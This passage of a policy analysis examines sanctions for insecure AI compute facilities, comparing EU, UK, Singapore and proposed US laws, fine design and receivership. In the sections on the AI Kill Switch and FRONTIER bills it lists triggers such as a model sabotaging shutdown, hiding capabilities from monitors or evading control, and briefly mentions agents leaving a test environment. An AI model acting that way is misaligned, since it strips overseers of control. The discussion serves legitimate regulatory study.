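Suppose the authority bans training at the example facility for 30 days, while the operator restores the second-person check on copying model weights. Assume that the AI developer uses half of its 70% share for training, that none of the 200 smaller customers trains models, and that revenue is proportional to capacity. The alternative is to switch off a fifth of the chips for the same period. The site normally earns:

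$10 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $822 million in 30 days

| Order lasting 30 days | Revenue lost | Revenue kept |
|---|---|---|
| Close the whole site | $822 million | None |
| Ban training (35% of capacity) | $288 million | $534 million |
| Switch off a fifth of the chips | $164 million | $658 million |

The cap on chips is less burdensome but poorly suited to the breach, because the developer could keep training on the chips still running, and every new model would give thieves something more to steal. A ban on training would prevent that, and Anthropic delayed its own pre-training for much the same reason. As with a growth cap, the authority would also have to forbid copying the weights already on the site until the check works again.

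Either order would probably push the site into a loss. Its normal margin is about $123 million in 30 days, and idling the chips saves little except electricity. If the ban on training lasted a year, the site would lose $3.5 billion in revenue, more than twice its yearly margin. Wells Fargo stayed profitable through seven years of its cap, but an operator with $22 billion of debt could not withstand this restriction for nearly as long.

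A training pause might cost the operator almost nothing. Large customers often reserve capacity under long contracts, so a developer that may have done nothing wrong might owe the full price for chips it was not allowed to use. The operator would then have little reason to fix its breach quickly. The license could prevent this by requiring contracts that release customers from paying for capacity idled by the operator's own breach.

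## Step-by-step sanctions in current laws and bills for data centers and AI

An authority needs specific legal power to ban training at a site while letting customers stay connected. European law already sets out a sequence of sanctions for many data center and cloud companies, though few of the steps would close anything. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would let officials restrict AI models in an emergency, but neither would require licenses for the buildings where the models run.

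### Europe's cybersecurity directive

NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity directive, covers data center and cloud providers. The larger ones normally count as "essential entities", which face the closest supervision. They must manage their security risks and report serious incidents. The directive works through national laws, which member states were supposed to apply from October 18, 2024, though many were late.

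Article 32 lists the powers each country must give its authorities. An authority can warn an operator, give it binding instructions with deadlines, order it to stop a practice, or make it carry out an auditor's recommendations. It can appoint a monitoring officer for a fixed period and make the operator publicize its breach. It can also add a fine to any of these measures. Under Article 34, the maximum fine for an essential entity must be at least €10 million or 2% of its group's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

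If the warnings, instructions or orders don't work, the authority sets a final deadline. After that it can suspend a certification or authorization for some or all of the operator's services, or ask a court or certifying body to do so. It can also ask a court to bar the chief executive temporarily from managing the company. It doesn't have to impose a fine or appoint a monitoring officer first. The suspension and the ban end once the operator does what the authority required. According to the directive's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital NIS2 133*, such measures ultimately affect users.

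An authority can suspend an operator's authorization only if the operator has one. NIS2 does not itself require a license to run a data center, so unless another law does, the authority may have nothing to suspend. Barring the chief executive avoids this problem and puts pressure on the person who decides whether to pay for repairs, without interrupting customers' service.

At the example facility, the authority could order the operator to restore, within days, the second-person check on copying model weights. It would normally have to share its preliminary findings first, but could skip this step if waiting would hinder efforts to prevent an incident. Once the operator had complied, the authority could not suspend anything, even if managers had hidden the check's absence for five months. It could still impose a fine, which would be $200 million at 2% of turnover.

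It is unclear whether any country has used NIS2 to suspend a data center's or cloud provider's authorization. The European Commission must review the directive by October 17, 2027, and its report may show how often authorities have used these powers.

### Reaching cloud providers through banks

DORA, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), covers the technology that banks, insurers and other financial firms depend on. European regulators designate some suppliers as critical, and in November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. One of the EU's three financial supervisory agencies oversees each of these suppliers and can demand information, inspect sites and recommend changes.

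If a supplier doesn't cooperate, Article 35 in the European Union (2022) text provides for a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. For the operator of the example facility, the maximum would be:

$10 billion ÷ 365 × 1% ≈ $274,000 a day

Over six months that comes to about $50 million. The penalty enforces requests for documents, inspections and progress reports, but not the recommendations, which a supplier can reject if it explains why.

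Article 42 then lets national regulators put pressure on the supplier through its customers. Regulators tell banks about the risks they have found and can warn a bank that has not dealt with them. As a last resort, they can order the bank to suspend its use of the service or end the contract. Regulators must give the bank time to carry out its exit plan.

This would be a useful way to reach a foreign cloud provider whose buildings an authority cannot enter. But it leaves the work of moving to customers, and it only works on customers that are regulated. Many of the example facility's 200 smaller customers would not be. It is unclear whether regulators have yet imposed a daily penalty or ordered a bank to stop using a supplier.

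### Data centers in Britain and Singapore

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend Britain's cybersecurity rules to data centers. The UK government argues that 28% of businesses rely on data center services, so an outage can spread well beyond the technology industry. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the rules would cover data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them.

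As introduced, the bill set the highest fine for ordinary breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers could also give operators directions on national security grounds.

When Mondaq published *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the UK bill of that name had reached its report stage in the House of Lords, one of its last steps. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on October 19, 2026, to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen. It is unclear whether the bill has since become law. Even if it has, operators may not have new duties yet, because its provisions would take effect through later secondary legislation, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

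Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon. The government objected that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", Mondaq reports. That is a good objection to a switch that stops all AI, but a much weaker one to a power to slow or stop a single model.

Singapore has come closer to licensing compute facilities with its Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament passed on October 7, 2026. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need licenses under the bill. The thresholds are 10 megawatts of capacity or average revenue of S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their Singapore turnover, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*.

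The licenses cover physical security, recovery from failures and energy efficiency, but apparently not which models the computers train. Operators may also face action if they break promises about economic benefits. This gives officials power over matters unrelated to safety, much like the broad public interest duty in American broadcasting.

### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The EU AI Act gives the Commission a separate set of powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on the companies that provide these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Article 93 then lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

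Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding, much like a consent order. Under Article 101, a provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

As enacted in 2024, Article 101 has no daily penalty that grows until the provider complies. A recall takes a model off the European market but does not stop its training or its use elsewhere. It is unclear whether the Commission has used either article since August. Four months is a short time for an evaluation and a dialogue, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

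### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House on July 23, 2026. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all users, and shut the model down.

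The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
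- loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the first requires actual harm, so a model that changed its own safety restrictions could trigger an emergency order before anyone was hurt. But an incident must already have happened outside red-teaming or other structured testing, so evidence that a model is dangerous would not be enough on its own.

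The bill also describes milder measures for a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow a model down, limit its users or its share of computing, disable one capability, or move work to a backup or an earlier version. The bill only directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to take these steps, though its sponsors present them as an established framework of graduated responses.

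Any emergency order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A court could use that test to strike down an excessive shutdown, but the Secretary would not have to try slowing the model first. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied with the order. Officials would then check its compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The bill does not require the company to secure the preserved weights against theft.

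The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery.

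The order would have no end date, and the Secretary would not have to state what the company must do to get it lifted. Anthropic faced the same problem after the June 2026 export order.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

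Such a risk would have to involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute in a specified way, such as by helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Secretary could act before such an incident happened.

An order could apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while a particular safeguard was missing. For example, it could bar training until a security control worked. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, normally, new models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer break it would also be liable, including a data center that kept running a suspended model for its customer.

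A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. Commerce would have to share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the provisional order.

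A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. These terms would correct the worst faults of the June 2026 order.

Court review is weaker because, apart from constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A 45-day ban on training at the example facility would cost the company about $432 million in revenue. If the Secretary let the order lapse, a court might never decide whether it had been reasonable. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, which limits abuse but does not compensate the company. A federal court in Washington would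 review final orders, which would stay in force unless the judge suspended them.

Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who violated one willfully could also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and ten years in prison.

The bill would also require outside checks before an emergency, by having the largest developers hire a government-licensed auditor that reports to them and to Commerce at least every six months. The auditor would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Each developer would choose its own auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. The bill provides for license revocation only for auditors. Commerce would have to revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence or seriously departed from its approved plan.

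### Arguments over the two bills

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors argue that no law requires developers to maintain a working way to stop their models. They cite the July attack on Hugging Face and complain that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, argues that reliable controls would help developers sell to customers in riskier industries.

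The Kill Switch Act does not clearly cover either incident. Its list of triggers does not include getting around a model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack arose during structured testing, although its agents had left the test environment by then.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick based the June order on foreign military intelligence, so a later secretary might get around the rule by citing a similar reason. The rule might also conflict with the Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both as written, a developer could argue that some of Homeland Security's shutdown orders were unenforceable.

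TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises concerns about businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down. The Kill Switch Act requires notice to users where practicable. The FRONTIER Act does not, and under it Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so customers might first learn of a provisional order when their service stopped.

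Both bills also give the final decision to a single cabinet secretary. The Commerce Secretary would have to consult an under secretary for AI security but could overrule that official. The disputes over ABC and Anthropic make it reasonable to worry that a secretary could use emergency powers against a company the president dislikes. The FRONTIER Act's hearing and written findings would make this harder, but only after the first few weeks.

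The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own duties on AI risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office cites laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what this provision targets. One national rule would be simpler for developers, but states could do less if federal officials failed to enforce it.

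In late August, PolicyRisk's legislative tracking page *AI Kill Switch Act* still listed that bill as in committee. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Steps the laws leave out

| Law or bill | Applies to | Intermediate steps | Most severe step | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
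| NIS2 | Company and its services | Warnings, instructions, monitoring officer, fines | Suspended authorization or barred chief executive | A license that authorities can always suspend |
| DORA | Company, partly through its financial customers | Recommendations and daily penalties | Banks must stop using the service | A penalty for rejecting a recommendation |
| UK bill | Company running a data center above a set size | Instructions and fines | National security directions | An operating license |
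| EU AI Act | Model and its provider | Dialogue, binding commitments, required repairs, fines | Withdrawal or recall from the EU market | Daily penalties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Model and its provider | Slowing a model, disabling a capability, cutting off accounts | Shutdown | An end date for orders |
| FRONTIER Act | Model and its developer | Audits, fines, partial restrictions | Suspension of development, deployment and internal use | Notice to customers and early court review |

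None of these laws or bills expressly lets an authority cap a site's computing capacity or stop it from expanding. They also do not provide for someone else to run a site after its operator loses control of it. DORA comes closest to planning for customers because it requires banks to have exit plans, but it does not require the cloud provider to keep operating while the banks leave.

The American bills are better suited to dealing with a dangerous model than with an insecure facility. At the example facility, an order suspending one model would leave all the weights stored there exposed to theft, including those of models too small for either bill to cover. To get the breach fixed, the authority would need power over the facility's operator, which might not have developed any of the models.

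## How large a fine has to be

Most of these laws and bills rely on fines at some stage. Whether a fine would deter a company, even the $20 million a day in the AI Kill Switch Act, depends on how much the company gains by breaking the rules and how likely the authority is to catch it. If detection is unlikely enough, no fine that the company can pay will deter it.

### Gain, harm and the chance of detection

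The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated offenders as people who compare what they expect to gain and lose. If an operator cares only about its average profit, a fine deters a breach when:

chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach

To deter an operator that has a 10% chance of having to pay, a fine must be more than ten times the operator's gain. That chance depends on the authority detecting the breach, proving it and collecting the fine, so it is lower if the authority can find breaches but can't prove them.

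A second rule bases the fine on harm. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that an offender should pay for the harm it caused, divided by the chance of having to pay, so that on average it pays for all the harm it causes. The two rules conflict when the gain is larger than the harm. Suppose an operator files a report a week late because its staff are repairing a failed cooling system. Under the harm rule, the operator might sensibly file late and accept a small fine, whereas a fine based on gain would be meant to deter the delay.

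When a breach causes more harm than the offender gains from it, a fine based on either the harm or the gain should deter it, but a fine based on harm leaves more room for error. In a 1994 paper, *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim or the Gain to the Injurer?*, Polinsky and Shavell pointed out that if the penalty is based on gain, slightly underestimating the gain can leave a very harmful act profitable.

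The example facility's missing check on copying model weights shows how far apart the two rules can be. Assume that the operator saved $2.5 million in wages over the five months, that the gap raised the chance of a theft by one percentage point, and that a theft would do $50 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is:

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

With a 10% chance of detection, the gain rule requires a fine of just over $25 million and the harm rule requires $5 billion. Nobody can estimate the harm from stolen weights with much confidence, but even if it were a tenth as large, the harm rule would still require a fine about twenty times as large as the gain rule's.

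### The deterrence trap

John Coffee, a law professor, described the limits of fines in *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick* (1981). He imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of detection were below 10%, the fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter the crime, and the company couldn't pay it. Coffee called this the deterrence trap.

To see when the example facility would fall into it, suppose the operator breaks its license in a more profitable way, by adding chips without permission until they make up a fifth of the site's capacity. In a year, those chips would bring in $2 billion in revenue. The site's profit margin is 15%, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its costs and the assumed revenue, so the operator would gain $300 million. That margin is close to the operating margin of about 17% that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing,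 reported for 2024 in its stock market prospectus, though interest on its debts turned that profit into a loss.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed for the missing check | Fine needed for the unlicensed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5 million | $600 million |
| 10% | $25 million | $3 billion |
| 2% | $125 million | $15 billion |

Research on other corporate offenses suggests that the middle row is not too pessimistic. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) estimated that American price-fixing conspiracies had at most a 13–17% chance of being caught in any given year. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to change auditors and came under extra scrutiny. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this episode to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light.

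The site earns $1.5 billion a year, or $7.5 billion over the five-year life of its chips. Selling it might not raise any more for the authority, because a sale at half the building cost would bring in $22 billion, all of which the owner owes to its lenders. If $7.5 billion is the most the operator can pay, fines stop deterring the unlicensed chips when the chance of detection falls below:

$300 million ÷ $7.5 billion = 4%

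This assumes the operator bought the chips for the purpose. If it already owned them and would otherwise have left them idle, obeying would have saved it little except electricity, so its gain would be about $1.9 billion. The trap would then start at a 25% chance of detection. An authority that used the lower estimate would make the mistake Polinsky and Shavell warned about.

### Harm that no company could pay for

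If thieves stole a model's weights and used them to do $50 billion of harm, the operator could pay for only a small part of it. Its own loss would be the same whether the harm was $50 billion or $500 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper of that name.

The gain rule doesn't solve the problem, because the fine it sets doesn't depend on how much harm a theft would do. A fine of just over $25 million makes skipping the check unprofitable on average, but an operator that misjudges the odds or is close to bankruptcy may skip it anyway.

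The authority should therefore fine operators for missing controls before anyone steals anything. Even then, the $5 billion fine needed under the harm rule would take most of what the example operator could pay. Improving detection costs far less. If the $30 million-a-year monitor described earlier raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the fine needed would fall to $1 billion.

### Four ways to set the amount

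California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a fixed maximum fine. It requires companies that train the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

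A fixed sum per violation is easy to understand, but the total fine depends heavily on how a court counts violations. SB 53 doesn't say whether five months without a promised security control is one violation or about 150, one for each day, so the maximum could be $1 million or about $150 million. The law would apply to the operator of the example facility only if the operator also developed models.

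The state maximums used to be higher. Legislators reduced SB 53's from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York cut the RAISE Act's limits by 90%. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the original limits as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, based fines on what the developer had spent on computing. The rates were up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the fine for a first violation could have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's limit of $1 million.

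One argument for the lower amounts is that a law mainly requiring companies to publish documents may not need fines large enough to deter a catastrophe. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which covers these two laws and Illinois's SB 315, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But SB 53 also penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety plan, and the maximum fine is only 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

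A daily fine gives the operator a reason to repair a fault quickly, and an operator that hides a breach for longer owes more. A daily fine works poorly for breaches that are over within an hour, such as copying a model's weights to an outside server.

Basing a fine on turnover, as the EU AI Act does, adjusts it to the company's size but not its profits. A fine of 3% of turnover would take a fifth of the example facility's yearly margin, but all the profit of a company with a 3% margin. An AI developer that had spent billions on training but sold very little would owe almost nothing, apart from any fixed minimum.

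The fourth design makes the offender pay a multiple of its profit. This is closest to Becker's rule, because a fine of four times the gain deters any breach with more than a 25% chance of detection. In 2013 JPMorgan repaid $125 million in profits and paid a $285 million penalty to settle claims that it had manipulated electricity markets. The total was about 3.3 times the profit, which is enough to deter a breach only if the chance of detection is above roughly 30%. Export controls use a similar multiplier but apply it to the value of the transaction. A June 2026 bill would raise the maximum from twice that value to four times, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

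Basing the fine on what the operator gained works for the unlicensed chips, since the authority could estimate the profit from the operator's accounts. For the missing check it works very badly, because a fine of four times the wages saved would be only $10 million.

### Current maximum fines

An AI company with $65 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $178 million a day. The last column compares each fine with that amount.

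| Law, bill or regulator | Maximum fine | Share of one day's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.6% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.6% or 1.7% |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 1,100%, or 11 days' revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million a day, or $20 million for breaking an emergency order | 1.1% or 11% |
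| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | 0.6% or 5.6% |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | About $1.6 million per violation per day (2025) | 0.9% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $372,000 per violation per day (2025) | 0.2% |

Developers must register under New York's RAISE Act by January 1, 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The fine for failing to file the required disclosures is only $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The FRONTIER Act would set a fine of $10,000 a day for running a model without a current registration, but even that is only $3.65 million a year.

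An earlier federal bill would have fined developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part in a testing program. That minimum is only 0.6% of daily revenue for the company in the table, so the fine would hurt that company only if a court set it well above the minimum. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* nevertheless described the fine as enough to "bite even the sector's largest companies".

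The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day, or more than $7 billion a year, is a better threat, but the product a company is ordered to turn off may earn more than that. A company that openly disobeys is certain to be caught, so Becker's rule requires the fine to exceed everything the company gains by keeping the product on. If the model brings in more than about 11% of the company's revenue, and turning it off saves little, paying the fine would cost less than obeying. The government would then need a court order to stop the model. The FRONTIER Act makes that easier by requiring the court to issue one once officials show that the company has broken an emergency order or is about to.

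The same $20 million would be devastating to the example facility, which takes in $27 million a day and keeps about $4 million after costs. A compute law that covers both large AI companies and facility operators therefore shouldn't set the same daily fine for both.

Bills aimed at data centers propose much smaller sums. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, introduced in July 2026, would require sites of 25 megawatts or more to report their water and electricity use, among other things. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) puts the bill's penalties at up to $50,000 a day for negligent failures and $100,000 for knowing ones. The higher fine for knowing failures is sensible, since an operator that breaks a rule on purpose is more likely to hide the violation.

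The nuclear regulator's fines are also small, but it can close a plant, which costs the owner far more. A compute authority could manage with modest fines if it could close facilities, but it would need much larger ones if fines were its only sanction.

### Do large fines change behavior?

Fines can change behavior, though much of the evidence concerns ordinary fines rather than very large ones. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the reduction came from the fine's effect on the regulator's reputation, so mills that had not been fined also improved. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

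Publicity about a fine can also deter violations. The American workplace safety agency used to issue press releases about penalties above a cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared the areas around workplaces fined just above the cutoff with those around workplaces fined just below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. The penalties on either side of the cutoff were almost equal, so their size can't explain the difference.

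Results for very large fines are less encouraging. *Does Environmental Enforcement Slow the Treadmill of Production?* (Stretesky, Long and Lynch, 2013) found no sign that companies released less toxic pollution after receiving large environmental penalties. In October 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that between 10% and 20% of major corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. Neither finding shows that large fines are useless, because companies that commit serious offenses differ from others, and big companies have more chances to offend and attract more investigators.

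The reputation effect may be the most useful result for a compute authority. With only a handful of very large sites, every operator would probably follow a case against another closely. The authority should publish each fine and the breach that led to it, and impose moderate fines reliably rather than save its powers for one spectacular case.

### Who ends up paying

Shareholders, including those who bought their shares after the breach, normally bear most of a corporate fine. Workers may lose jobs if the company cuts spending. A one-time fine doesn't make it more expensive to serve the next customer, so an operator with strong competitors would struggle to recover the fine by raising prices. An operator with scarce capacity might be able to. If the fine bankrupts the operator, customers could lose their service.

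Coffee proposed an "equity fine" to protect workers and customers. The company would give newly issued shares to a public fund, which would reduce the value of everyone else's shares but leave the company with its cash. The operator of the example facility could therefore still afford to repair its security controls. The fund should sell the shares or manage them independently of the authority, because otherwise the government would profit from treating the operator leniently. An equity fine can be larger than the company's spare cash but not larger than the value of the company, so it only partly solves the deterrence trap.

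A company could also put each site in a subsidiary with few assets and let that subsidiary go bankrupt after a large fine. The law should make the parent company liable too.

### Penalties for executives

A manager gains much less from a breach than the company does, so a much smaller penalty can deter the manager. Suppose the example facility's security chief skips the second-person check to keep staff costs down, and earns a $50,000 bonus for the savings. With a 10% chance of detection, a personal penalty of just over $500,000 would outweigh the bonus, compared with $25 million for the company. Losing a career in the industry could cost a senior manager more than $500,000.

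Penalties for executives can take years. In January 2020, more than three years after the scandal over unauthorized accounts broke, Wells Fargo's former chief executive, John Stumpf, agreed to pay the OCC $17.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation in 2023.

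The FRONTIER Act sets prison terms of up to ten years for anyone who willfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation of an emergency order. An executive who told staff to ignore an order could therefore go to prison even if others carried out the instruction. But the prison terms would not apply to a manager who hid a missing security check before any order existed, and most breaches of a compute license would probably happen when no emergency order was in effect.

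Personal penalties also give managers a stronger reason to hide problems or blame junior staff. At Peach Bottom, the NRC proposed fining dozens of operators even though it held managers partly responsible for letting the misconduct continue. A compute authority should impose personal penalties on the people who control the budget and sign reports to the regulator. It should also forbid the company and its insurers from paying those penalties for them.

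### Rewards for reporting a breach

If an operator can pay less by reporting its own breach, the authority learns about breaches it might never have found. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that an operator will report only if the reduced fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection. An operator that reports is certain to pay, while one that stays silent pays only if the authority finds out.

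With a 10% chance of detection and a $25 million fine, staying silent about the missing check costs $2.5 million on average. Reporting it with a 50% discount on the fine would cost $12.5 million. For reporting to cost no more than silence, the discount would have to be at least 90%.

The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy comes close to this. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions can avoid the entire punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. In the example facility, the operator would owe $2.5 million, so reporting would cost less than staying silent if the full fine were above $25 million. Managers who had known about the gap for months would already have missed the deadline.

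The AI Kill Switch Act merely lists voluntary disclosure and good-faith efforts to comply among the factors that the Secretary must consider when setting a fine. An operator could not know in advance how much reporting a violation would reduce its fine, so its lawyers might well advise it to say nothing.

SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorized access to model weights only if it results in death or injury, so it gives them little reason to reveal a theft that causes neither. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and this may raise the chance of detection more than the reporting rule does.

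### Deposits that the operator can earn back

Once a company has paid an ordinary fine, it has no further financial reason to finish its repairs. An authority could instead hold the money in escrow, an account that neither side can use freely, and return it as the company meets set conditions. Since 1977, American law has similarly required surface mining companies to post a bond before digging, which they get back in stages as they restore the land.

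Suppose the example facility's operator deposited $500 million. The authority could return half once the monitor confirmed that the second-person check worked, and most of the rest after a year without another lapse. If the operator could otherwise have earned 10% a year on the money, the deposit would cost it about $137,000 a day. Missing a deadline could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. The authority should keep part of the deposit whatever happens, because an operator that expected all its money back would have less reason to avoid the breach in the first place.

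The authority should collect the deposit when it grants the license, since an operator in trouble may already have spent its cash or promised it to lenders. The deposit should also be actual money rather than a promise to pay. Some American states let large coal companies guarantee their own bonds without setting anything aside, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 while they still had land to restore.

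## Taking over a business or forcing its sale: Silicon Valley Bank, Nexperia and TikTok

A deposit gives managers a reason to finish repairs, but it is a weak safeguard if they hid the fault. The authority could instead put someone else in charge of the site, or make the owner sell it, while customers keep their service. American officials sold Silicon Valley Bank 16 days after it failed, using a law written for failed banks. The Dutch government intervened at the chipmaker Nexperia under a 1952 law, and more than a year later the two sides were still fighting over the company. Congress told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the country, and a deal came a year after the deadline.

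### Who takes control

In a receivership, an appointed official takes control of a firm or its assets and runs them, sells them or winds them up. A conservator also takes control but tries to restore the firm to normal operation. In a forced sale, the owner stays in charge until a buyer takes over, and the government sets a deadline and a penalty for missing it. American bank law has the most detailed rules for receivership and conservatorship, so the table follows it.

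| | Receivership | Conservatorship | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The receiver | The conservator, with most of the existing staff | The owner, until the sale |
| Owners | Lose control and get only what is left after creditors | Lose control but may keep their shares | Get the sale price, which may be low |
| Lenders | Keep their collateral if they have any, or wait in line | Usually go on collecting payments | Get repaid, or accept the buyer as borrower |
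| Contracts | The receiver can keep, transfer or cancel them | Mostly continue | Pass to the buyer, sometimes only if the other party agrees |
| How it ends | Sale or liquidation | Recovery, sale or receivership | The buyer takes over, or the penalty applies |

The rules on contracts matter most for a business that has to stay open. A bank's receiver can cancel a burdensome contract and pay only the other side's direct losses. Most suppliers can't end their contracts just because the bank has failed, and for 90 days they need the receiver's consent to end them over any other default. A similar rule for compute facilities would stop the power company from cutting off a site's electricity when a receiver took over.

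Conservatorships can last many years. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac entered theirs in September 2008 and were still in them 16 years later.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups, and most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. California's bank regulator closed the bank the next morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The takeover was not a penalty for breaking the bank's license, so the case shows how a takeover works, but not when one is justified.

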